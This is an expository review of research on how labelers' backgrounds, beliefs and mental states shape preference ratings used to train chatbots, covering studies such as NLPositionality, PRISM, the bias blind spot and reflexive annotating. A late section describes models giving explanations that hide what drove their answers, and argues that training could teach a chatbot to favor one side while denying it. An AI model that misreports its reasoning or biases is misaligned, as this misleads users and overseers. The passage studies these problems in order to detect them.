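In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to judge items that labelers had already judged for two datasets. They took 300 descriptions of conduct from Social Chemistry and 300 possibly hateful statements from Dynahate, favoring items likely to divide opinion. The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people join studies to learn about themselves, and 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings.

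For each group of volunteers, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated these averages with the original labels. They did the same with the answers of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of judgments rose and fell exactly together.

| Group of volunteers | Conduct ratings given | Social Chemistry labels | GPT-4 on conduct | Dynahate labels |
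|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Grew up in Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Grew up in African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Grew up in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Christian | 1,969 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Jewish | 204 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Hindu | 201 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Muslim | 319 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

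The labels in both datasets generally matched best with the judgments of volunteers who were White, college-educated, in their twenties and from English-speaking countries. The original labelers were mostly White women from the United States or Britain. Santy and colleagues conclude that the labelers' background influenced the labels, as the inheritance claim predicts.

The size of the gaps is less certain. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per description of conduct, while those from African-Islamic countries gave about one. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so the first group's ratings would correlate better with the labels even if both groups held the same opinions. But noise cannot fully explain the gaps, because volunteers from Confucian countries gave fewer than two ratings per description and their ratings still had a correlation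 of 0.75 with the labels.

Ratings of some items differed by religion. Christians on average rated going to church to practice one's religion as good (1.33, where 0 means "okay"), while Buddhists gave it 0.00 and people with no religion 0.05. These are differences in values, so no group is making an error.

### How much background explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variation in individual ratings a labeler's background explains. They analyzed ten sets of ratings with a regression that separates differences between labelers of different backgrounds from differences between texts. The table shows seven of the ten sets. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of disagreement about the same text that labelers' backgrounds explain.

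| What people judged | Background | Text | Neither | Background's share of disagreement over the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct, volunteers worldwide | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 1% |
| Hate speech, volunteers worldwide | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% | 3% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11% |
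| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Conduct, mostly US labelers | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 15% |

The first two rows use the volunteers' ratings from *NLPositionality*, the same data in which groups seemed to differ so much. Group averages can differ clearly even when membership predicts little about one person's rating, because averaging cancels most of the differences among a group's members. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points in their average rating, and members typically differ from their own group's average by 1 point. With a thousand people in each group, a researcher would easily detect the difference between the averages. But group membership would explain only 1 percent of the variation in ratings, and a randomly chosen member of the higher-rating group would rate higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about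 56 percent of the time.

The "neither" column combines stable differences between individuals with passing influences such as inattention, so it is not a measure of personal bias. The error model treats those passing influences as noise. Hu and Collier used a simple regression that leaves out combinations of traits, so a better model might explain more.

In the earlier example, disclosure lowered the expected squared error from 29 to 27.2. Background explained about 7 percent of the variance between trainers in that example, roughly the middle of the range in the last column. Subtracting a labeler's predicted lean would therefore leave most of the disagreement between labelers.

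Background can matter much more on polarized political questions. Hu and Collier analyzed how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election and found that background explained 72 percent of the variation, though they counted political attitudes and behavior as background, along with traits such as age and gender. The parties disagree more about the minimum wage than about whether a tweet is ironic, so a labeler's party might predict ratings of replies about the minimum wage better than the table suggests.

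### Political leaning and specific beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether specific beliefs predict ratings better than broad identities do. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English without being prejudiced or vulgar, and five contained swearwords. Participants also answered questions about their politics and about beliefs such as whether society should restrict offensive speech.

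More conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.57 for a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denial that racial inequality exists, and 0.53 for the belief that hate speech harms its targets. Political leaning thus explains about 19 percent of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared), and racist beliefs about 33 percent. These shares are higher than most in the table above partly because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removed much of the noise.

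In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post, as in an ordinary labeling project. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of the prejudiced posts, but the researchers reported no significant or nearly significant association with political leaning. A developer may therefore learn more by asking labelers about the subject at hand than by asking which party they support. For the minimum wage, the developer might ask whether they think most employers could afford to pay more.

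Conservatives were less likely than liberals to call the prejudiced posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. So a developer who raised every toxicity rating from conservatives by the same amount would correct the first difference but enlarge the second.

### Differences between groups or between people

A researcher can mistake the ratings of a few unusual people for a group difference. *POPQUORN*, a collection of ratings, includes 13,036 judgments that 262 people made of Reddit comments, about 50 each. In the original analysis, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black labelers rated comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White labelers did on a five-point scale. That analysis accounted for differences between comments but not for stable differences between labelers. If one labeler is unusually strict, her 50 ratings can look like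 50 separate pieces of evidence about her group.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed these ratings and three other collections, accounting for each labeler's personal tendency to rate high or low. With that adjustment, no background trait had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN or in a collection of hate speech ratings. Their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects toward zero, so this does not prove that background has no influence.

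Combinations of traits still mattered. In the hate speech collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. A developer who knew only a labeler's age would therefore not know which way to adjust a rating. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older labelers' ratings more than younger labelers' ratings.

Maurer and colleagues also tested whether such patterns held for new labelers. They randomly split the 4,309 labelers in an international dataset into two equal groups that had similar backgrounds and had rated the same comments. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups. For example, labelers from Egypt responded differently to abusive words in one group but not clearly in the other. A developer who used the first group to estimate a correction for Egyptian labelers might therefore be wrong to apply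 it to the second.

Where a labeler is from can nevertheless have a strong effect. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that labelers from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If a labeler in the comparison group had a 50 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar labeler from Africa would have about a 6 percent chance. In the same analysis, differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation, leaving 8 percent for labelers' backgrounds and everything else. A trait can strongly affect one group's ratings and still explain little of the variation among all labelers.

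### Background as a substitute for a labeler's record

Researchers disagree about whether background helps a model predict an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added information about labelers' backgrounds to models that predict toxicity ratings and found no significant improvement. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports an improvement. Its model missed a labeler's rating by an average of 0.88 points when it saw only the text, 0.79 when it also had demographic information, and 0.69 when survey answers were added to both.

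The difference may arise because the models started with different information. Orlikowski and colleagues' models had already learned how each labeler tended to rate, and background added little, while the other model began with no information about the labeler. The jury-learning system of Gordon and colleagues fits this explanation, since its average error fell from 0.81 with demographic information alone to 0.61 when it also learned from each labeler's past ratings. But adding labelers' identities made predictions worse in *When the Majority is Wrong*, so the benefit depends on how a model uses them. For a labeler who has already rated hundreds of replies, a developer may do better to model those ratings than to ask about religion or party.

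Putting a description of the labeler in a prompt gives less consistent results. Hu and Collier asked six large models to predict individual ratings with and without such a description. On average, the description modestly improved predictions on some measures, but it made GPT-4's predictions of toxicity ratings slightly worse. Disclosing a labeler's background can therefore fail to help a model even when the background contains some information about the rating.

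### Ratings of chatbot replies

Most of the studies so far concern other people's posts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead covers conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models, whose replies they scored from 1 to 100. Many of the 8,011 conversations were about subjects the participants considered controversial or important to their values. The dataset links each score to a profile that includes the person's age, education, religion and country.

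The models' rankings changed with participants' location. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so chance may account for some of these shifts. All the participants spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

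Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences also differed when they asked versions of the same question. In one group of matching prompts, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", but fourteen people are too few to establish how much religion contributed to the differences in preference.

The choice of labelers affected which model won. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of the American participants choose a favorite model for everyone. Compared with a representative sample of 100, a sample of 100 White people tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher but that participants who were not White rated lower. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss those lower ratings.

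These ratings can reveal a disagreement only if the replies differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, another collection with information about the raters, after showing that existing methods of collecting preferences could not teach models certain preferences. One reason is that the replies people compare are often too similar. If four replies on the minimum wage all say that economists disagree, labelers from opposite parties may rank them alike. The developer would then find that party had little effect, although replies A and B from the first section might have shown a large one.

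### Judgments of truth

Questions about toxicity and good conduct have no accepted true answer, so the studies above measure leans rather than biases. Judging the accuracy of news reports is closer to a chatbot trainer's task. Researchers can use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as one possible standard for assessing the ratings of Democrats, Republicans and groups with equal numbers of both. Some American conservatives object that fact-checkers themselves lean left.

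Suppose Democrats agree with the fact-checkers on 85 of 100 headlines and Republicans on 70. Republicans may have made more mistakes, or the fact-checkers may have judged some headlines the way Democrats would, and a reader can't tell which from the two totals alone.

Suppose a politically balanced group agrees with the fact-checkers on 90 headlines. If the two parties' leans in the group are about equally strong, this is some evidence that the fact-checkers don't strongly favor either party. A mistake that the fact-checkers share with both parties would show up only on headlines that better evidence can settle, such as a claim about last month's unemployment rate.

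### Labelers whose judgments change

A labeler's ratings may change within a day, even though the labeler's background stays much the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in the PRISM data in which a person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on two occasions. The largest gap was 90 points. The researchers searched for large gaps, so these cases do not show how often people are inconsistent.

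Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that some of this variation could push many labelers in the same direction. They suggest that labelers who work under stress for long periods, or who read distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and approval. Similarly, a tired labeler might prefer a short, confident reply about the minimum wage to a longer one that explains the conflicting evidence.

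They illustrate the effect with assumed numbers. Suppose labelers normally prefer each of two replies half the time. If 20 percent of the ratings come from stressed labelers, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for it rises from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model that fits this rate exactly scores the comforting reply about 0.12 points higher than the other. Under the first section's assumptions, reinforcement learning would then multiply the chatbot's odds of giving that reply by about 3.3.

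The same person may judge differently after a day of reading about violence. Labelers working under the same conditions would share this bias, so hiring more of them would not remove it. Disclosing their religion or nationality would not reveal it either.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from moderators of harmful content, not from people who rank chatbot replies. They predict that labelers prefer comforting replies more strongly as they read more distressing material, but testing this would require companies' records of who rated what and when. The hypothesis would be weaker if labelers' preferences stayed stable over a working session, after accounting for changes in the subject and instructions.

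### Why one person judged as he or she did

Surveys of labelers can establish that groups differ on average, but inferring an individual's reasons from a group average is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. A difference between groups may also have a cause other than the labelers' backgrounds. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu labelers seemed to respond differently to texts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. When they inspected the data, they found that more Hindu labelers had happened to receive such texts and had tended to rate them as not hateful. They attributed the result to how labelers and texts were paired in the dataset, not to religion.

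Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label from Somewhere* that the relevant part of a person's background can also change from one judgment to the next. They base this on a study in which 30 crowd workers explained their fairness ratings as they made them. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues add in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that people who share a value may interpret it differently. For example, two people could belong to the same party and church, but one may think fairness means helping those who are worst off while the other thinks it means treating similar cases alike.

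Suppose a developer knows that a labeler is a 52-year-old Republican from Texas who marked down a reply saying that moderate increases in the minimum wage have had little effect on jobs. Her politics may have influenced her. She may also have once had to lay off staff at her own restaurant, or she may have noticed that the reply misreports a study. If she noticed a real mistake, adjusting her rating to offset her party's influence would push the chatbot back toward that mistake.

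## Experiments on self-examination by trainers

The labeler from Texas may know whether her politics, her restaurant or a misreported study led her to mark the reply down. A developer could ask her, and she might change her rating while thinking about how to answer. How much this would help depends on how well people can detect what influences their own judgment.

### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

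The argument for self-examination comes largely from feminist philosophy of science. In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway argued that everyone observes the world from a particular position, and that scientists who claim to have no position are hiding theirs. She thought people become more objective when they acknowledge that their view is partial and take responsibility for it, but she did not conclude that all views are equally good. For example, a former restaurant owner may know things about hiring that an economist would miss, but little about living on the minimum wage.

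Sandra Harding used the term "strong objectivity" for requiring researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence. She argued that ordinary scientific checks can catch prejudices that differ between researchers, because another researcher will get a different result, but miss prejudices that a whole profession holds. This resembles the error model's distinction between personal and shared bias. Harding recommended starting research from the lives of people the profession has neglected, who are more likely to notice what its members take for granted.

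One objection is that a biased labeler examines herself with the same biased mind. If she distrusts economists who find little effect on jobs, she may review her reasons, decide her distrust is well founded, and become more confident in her rating.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that criticism has to come from other people. She treats objectivity as something a community achieves. Its members need places to criticize one another, common standards to appeal to, and enough equality that an objection counts whoever makes it. They must also change their views when the criticism is good. The InstructGPT project gave its labelers few opportunities to criticize one another, because only one person judged most comparisons. Even a group that met Longino's conditions could overlook an assumption that all its members shared, so it would need to include people who did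 not share it.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross tested whether people recognize in themselves the biases they see in others. They gave Stanford students descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency". Students rated how strongly they and other people showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues published their plans in advance and repeated the survey with larger samples.

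| Participants | Compared with | Own bias | Others' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students | Average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 Stanford students | Average classmate | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| 45 Hong Kong students | Average student at their university | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| 303 Americans online | Other people | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| 621 Americans online | Average American | 4.69 | 6.48 |

The Hong Kong students already knew about research on biased judgment but still rated themselves as less biased than their peers. A developer who gives labelers a lecture on bias should therefore not expect them to recognize their own biases.

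Pronin and colleagues argued that people overlook biases they cannot notice in action. The second group of Stanford students did not claim to procrastinate less or fear public speaking less than their classmates, and both shortcomings are hard to miss. In a survey, 76 airport travelers rated themselves less prone than other travelers to biases that are hard to notice, but about equally prone to obvious ones. The biases that are hard to notice also tended to be more embarrassing, so vanity may explain part of the difference. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people do claim to have fewer obvious shortcomings than others, though this effect was about a third as large as the one for biases.

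Some people are less biased than average, so a low rating of one's own bias may be correct. Another of the 2002 experiments is a better test of self-examination. Pronin and colleagues had 91 students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and were asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said the measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Most of the rest stood by their ratings, and 13 percent of the 79 thought they had been too modest.

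If about half of the 91 students were actually better than average, at least 33 of the 79 who rated themselves above average had overrated themselves. In that case, at least 14 of the students who denied any bias were wrong, even though they had read a description of it. In the replications, 21 percent of 43 Hong Kong students and 18 percent of 621 Americans admitted bias. These percentages include people who had not rated themselves above average, so they are not directly comparable with the original 24 percent.

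The last experiment partly supports Longino's answer. Twenty pairs of strangers took a supposed test of social intelligence and received made-up scores, one high and one low in each pair. In 15 pairs, the person with the high score considered the test more valid than the partner did. Members of these pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the scores had influenced each person's opinion. On average, they rated their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

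A partner can therefore see a bias that the biased person misses, but people may also see bias where there is only disagreement. In a review of this research, Pronin (2007) describes how people are convinced that their own perceptions reflect reality and so conclude that anyone who sees things differently must be biased. If a Democratic and a Republican labeler reviewed each other's ratings of the minimum-wage replies, each might dismiss the other as partisan. They would probably learn more if they had to point to a misreported study or an omitted finding.

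Pronin also explains why looking inward often fails. Bias mostly works outside awareness, yet people rely heavily on what they find when they search their own thoughts. A labeler who finds no partisan feeling may take this as evidence that her rating was fair.

### Considering the opposite

Judging evidence fairly is hard even when both sides see the same evidence. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper reported an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two supposed studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side considered the study that supported its own belief more convincing. A labeler does a similar task when she decides whether a chatbot has described the research on wages accurately.

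Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two remedies for bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite possibility, either through explicit instructions or through materials that made it easier to notice. One experiment concerned evidence on social issues, and the other how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

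The blind-spot studies suggest a reason. People who believe they are fair see nothing to change when asked to be fair. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task and does not require them to admit a bias. The labeler in the first section uses this strategy when she asks whether a study with the opposite result would have seemed as convincing. If she marked down a study of fast-food restaurants for its small sample, she can check whether she accepted an equally small sample in a study she liked.

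The strategy can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it in 2000 on anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. Chatbot replies often contain numbers, so a labeler who reads that a wage increase would eliminate 30 jobs per 1,000 might settle on an estimate too close to 30. Listing reasons the figure could be wrong might reduce that effect, though the study did not test labelers.

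A labeler can have good reason to react differently to opposite results. If twenty good studies find small job losses and a new one finds that employment doubled, she should examine the new study more closely. Considering the opposite prompts her to ask whether her extra doubt comes from the other twenty studies or from the conclusion she hoped for, but she still has to work out the answer.

Self-examination would be most valuable if it reduced shared bias, because combining trainers cannot reduce it. In the earlier example with 25 trainers, the expected squared error was 5, of which 4 came from the shared bias. Halving everyone's personal bias through self-examination would lower the error only to 4.73, while halving the shared bias would lower it to 2.

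Considering the opposite could reduce a shared bias, because the trainer does not have to know the bias exists. A labeler who asked whether someone might have printed with movable type before Gutenberg could look it up and find the Chinese printers. But she would have to question a claim that seemed obviously true, and labelers have neither the time nor a reason to do that for every such claim. A developer could choose some claims at random and require labelers to search for evidence against them.

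### Reminders to crowd workers

In *Understanding and mitigating worker biases in the crowdsourced collection of subjective judgments* (2019), Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, judge whether statements on contested subjects were neutral or expressed an opinion. Workers with strong opinions on a subject tended to give biased labels, and experienced workers also failed to set their opinions aside. The researchers reported that interventions, including reminders about bias, could improve the labels.

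This task is close to that of a trainer judging whether a reply about the minimum wage is balanced. The reminders were meant to keep a worker's opinion out of the label. More recent work on self-examination by labelers, including a study that Gadiraju co-wrote, is instead meant to record the worker's point of view.

### Reflexive annotating

Arzberger and colleagues adapted their procedure, "reflexive annotating", from the Social Identity Map, an exercise social scientists use to examine how their own backgrounds affect their research. Each of the 30 workers completed the procedure in three stages.

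First, the participants stated their ethnicity, their gender and whether they had a disability. Second, they noted how each of these had helped or hindered them in areas such as school and work. Third, they rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product, which the researchers had written to contain obvious issues of fairness. They highlighted the passages that had influenced them, gave each passage one or more labels such as "gender" or "class", and explained the connection.

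One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair". While explaining her view, she noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual applicants who spoke English perfectly. She had not considered this when rating the advertisement. But the workers gave their ratings before writing their explanations, so a developer who kept only the ratings would still have recorded "very fair".

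The same woman criticized the beauty advertisement because people with low incomes might feel excluded, and added that perfectionist ideals weigh more heavily on women. She labeled the passage only "gender". If a developer had used that label to train a model, the training data would not have shown that income mattered to her judgment. Arzberger and colleagues suggest that workers sometimes chose familiar categories over the ones that best matched their reasons.

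Other explanations were too short to interpret. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the advertisement used it, not whether she approved. Another told an interviewer that she had left out her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious. The phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made one woman feel good because she disliked her skin, while another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Neither woman had made a factual mistake that a trainer could correct.

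The exercise did make several workers more aware of gaps in their knowledge. One man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and one woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. A developer could use such remarks to decide which questions to send to someone else, as Longino's answer would suggest.

The exercise was also demanding for low-paid workers. One man told an interviewer that remembering his childhood efforts to fit in could be emotional, and a White woman said she felt guilty about her advantages. Another worker worried about privacy until she learned that the platform would not share her data. Some workers wrote almost nothing, and one man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision not to put in more effort, but the man may have been in a hurry or unsure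 what to write.

Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on the two texts and were paid £9 an hour. At that rate, reflection on 13,000 replies, about the number of prompts in InstructGPT's first stage, would cost roughly £31,000 in wages. A large developer could afford this, but keeping thousands of explanations from becoming routine might be harder.

All the workers did the exercise, so there was no comparison group to show whether it changed their ratings. Only five agreed to be interviewed, and they may have been more interested in reflection than the others. Their explanations also have the weakness that Pronin describes, because a worker who says that her gender influenced a rating is relying on introspection and may have found a plausible reason instead of the real one.

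### A conversation before labeling

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports a study with a comparison group. Its procedure, AXLE, asks labelers to think about their experience before they see anything to label. In one version, the labeler reads about an angry town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then asks questions that connect the scene with the labeler's own life, for up to five turns. Another model rewrites the conversation as a first-person story of at least 120 words, which the labeler reviews and can reread while working.

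Sixty people went through this procedure and 44 did not. Each person rated ten invented social media posts on one theme (immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality), from a set of 30. The posts contained no slurs, and the researchers chose them because people with different experiences might read them differently. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." People rated each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained their ratings.

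| Measure | With AXLE | Without AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Relevance of own identity or experience, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Variety of ratings per post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement between labelers | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Explanations based on own experience, group or knowledge of such rhetoric | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Explanations based only on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |

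Entropy measures how varied the ratings were. It is 0 if everyone gave a post the same rating and about 2.32 if the five ratings were equally common. Agreement was close to the chance level of 0 in both groups, as expected for posts chosen to divide people. The percentages in the last two rows come from 240 explanations by 24 of the participants.

AXLE thus increased variety and lowered agreement overall, but the results differed by subject. On posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed while variety rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, because labelers had moved in opposite directions. On posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and variety stayed roughly the same, so labelers had mostly moved in the same direction. On immigration, the subject with the most participants, agreement was slightly higher with AXLE.

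Munir and colleagues see the overall increase in variety as evidence that labelers were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That argument is weaker for the posts about religion, where the ratings moved together. The labelers may have noticed harm they would otherwise have missed, or a conversation about prejudice may have made them expect to find it. Participants who used AXLE also knew the study was about lived experience, which may have led them to rate their own experience as more relevant.

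Reflection did not make the labelers more tentative. In the sample of explanations, 71 percent from the AXLE group committed to a single reading of the post, compared with 64 percent from the other group. In both groups, 16.7 percent acknowledged that different people might read the post differently. Labelers remained confident but more often based their confidence on their own experience. Someone who had examined her background before rating replies on the minimum wage might likewise rely more on her years as an employer, although the developer had hoped she would discount them.

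The stories may have influenced the labelers in ways unrelated to their real experience. The researchers compared 12 stories with the conversations behind them and found that five included material the conversations didn't support. If the model made an experience sound more painful or more certain than the labeler had, she might judge posts by the model's version. Two of the 12 labelers ended every explanation with the same sentence about themselves, whatever the post said.

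At the end, participants in both groups saw how others had rated the same posts and why. They then wrote at least 80 words about what in their own background might explain the difference. The comparison gave them a form of criticism from others, as Longino recommends, but it came too late to affect the ratings. The exercise also produced an example of unreliable self-knowledge. One immigrant attributed their readings to education rather than immigration, although their earlier explanations had consistently relied on familiarity with the rhetoric in the posts.

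### Revealing a point of view and correcting an error

Neither Arzberger and colleagues nor Munir and colleagues tried to remove the influence of a labeler's background. Arzberger and colleagues consider that impossible and undesirable for value judgments, and Munir and colleagues count greater variety as a success. Their position makes sense when labelers supply evidence about what a community thinks, or have authority because they represent it. For example, a developer who wants to know how immigrants read a post does not want them to set aside their experience of immigration.

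When a question has a true answer, greater variety does not by itself improve the labels. Suppose reflection leads labelers to rely more on their own experience, and the typical size of personal bias in the error model rises from 3 to 4. The expected squared error then rises from 5 to 5.28 with 25 labelers, and from 29 to 36 with one. If the conversation also moved everyone's estimate in the same direction, as it seems to have done with the ratings of posts about religion, it would change the shared bias too, which would help if the labelers had been wrong in the opposite direction and do harm otherwise.

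The extra information could still be useful even if the ratings were no more accurate. The labeler in the last section might write that she marked the reply down because it misreported a study, and a developer could then check the study. A developer who knew only her party membership would not know to check it. Munir and colleagues suggest giving the stories to models that predict individual labelers' ratings. But 44 percent of the explanations in their sample had no detectable connection with the labeler's story, so a story may often be of little help in explaining why someone chose a particular rating.

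Neither study trained a model on its labels, so both leave open whether a chatbot would learn anything different from labelers who had examined themselves. A developer could test this by having two similar groups of labelers judge replies about facts that people often get wrong, with one group considering the opposite before each judgment. The developer could then train matching models on the two sets of ratings and count each model's errors on new questions. A third group could discuss its ratings with labelers of other backgrounds, which would test Longino's answer against the other two methods.

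### Whether a model can examine itself

A model that stands in for a trainer could also examine its own judgments. In the first phase of Constitutional AI, a model already criticizes its own answers using a written principle. Finding out why it gave an answer is harder, because the model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always the first. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern, much as a person's might. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now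 old, so the experiment shows that explanations can mislead in this way but not how often those of current models do.

A later paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model has information about itself that another model lacks. Owain Evans, one of its authors, described the method to the podcast host Daniel Filan. For example, a model might have to say whether it would continue a random sequence of digits with an odd or an even number. No continuation is correct, so different models give different ones. The researchers recorded how model A answered many such prompts, then fine-tuned both A and another model, B, to predict properties of A's answers. They trained the models on six kinds of task and tested them on six others. If A predicted its own answers better than B predicted them, A was probably using information beyond the recorded behavior that both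 had learned from.

Evans said that models were "really bad" at predicting themselves without this extra training. He suggested that a model may answer questions about itself using what it learned about language models in pretraining, because training has given it little reason to do anything else. According to the paper, models with the extra training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them on simple tasks, but the researchers did not succeed with more complex ones.

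Predicting an odd number is far easier than reporting a political lean, but a developer could adapt the method. Graham and colleagues' right-trained model chose the left-leaning option on 23 percent of political questions, and their left-trained model on 84 percent. A developer could ask each model how often it would choose that option. If they answered close to 23 and 84 percent, the developer could begin to trust reports from models whose lean nobody had measured, but if both answered 50 percent, their self-reports would be useless for this purpose.

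Ordinary training may make such reports less reliable. When a user asks a chatbot whether it is politically biased, labelers rate its answer as they would any other reply. If they prefer answers that it is neutral, training rewards that claim whether or not it is true. By the scoring argument, the chatbot could learn from the same labelers both to favor one side and to deny doing so.

A developer can check a model for bias without relying on the model's account of itself, by using a version of "considering the opposite" that no person could carry out. The developer gives the model a description of a study that found job losses and asks how convincing the study is. In a separate conversation, the developer gives it the same description with the result reversed and asks again. The model has no memory of the first conversation, so it cannot adjust its second answer to appear consistent. A large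 difference between the two ratings would show that the conclusion affected the model's judgment of the study.

The developer would then face the same question as the labeler, since a surprising result may deserve more doubt. It could reduce this problem by using results that are about equally plausible given the other research, but someone has to decide which results those are. The people who train the model may also disagree about which results on the minimum wage are equally plausible.

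## Disclosure to users: what developers publish and what people do with it

Someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage cannot see who rated its earlier replies or who wrote the rules the raters followed. A developer could publish this information and leave users to correct for any bias themselves. That would work only if the information helps users tell how the answer might be biased and they adjust for it by roughly the right amount.

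### Myrdal's value premises

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal made a similar proposal for social science in *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of the position of Black people in the United States. He thought researchers could not work without values, because values determine which questions they ask, which facts they consider relevant and which words they use. Researchers who claim to have no values still have them, but readers cannot see what they are. He wanted researchers to choose their values deliberately and state them openly as "value premises".

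For his own study, he chose what he called the American Creed, the belief in liberty, equality and fair opportunity that most Americans professed. He used it because it mattered in the society he was studying, and he did not claim to have proved it. Readers who rejected it could see which of his conclusions depended on it.

An economist who followed this advice might write that she gives more weight to a lost job than to raises of the same total value spread over many workers. A reader with other priorities could then accept her estimate of job losses but reject her recommendation.

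Myrdal's value premises differ from a description of the researcher. Readers who know that an economist is a 45-year-old Lutheran from Stockholm still don't know how she weighs a lost job. Stating one's values also doesn't correct factual errors, since a trainer could declare every value he holds and still wrongly credit Gutenberg with inventing movable type.

### Data statements and model positionality

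Later proposals for AI call for disclosing more about the people involved and less about their premises. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that anyone who publishes a collection of language data should describe why the texts were chosen, which variety of language they contain, who wrote or spoke them, and who labeled them. The description of the labelers would include their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. A developer could use this information to judge whether a system trained on the data would suit a different group of people.

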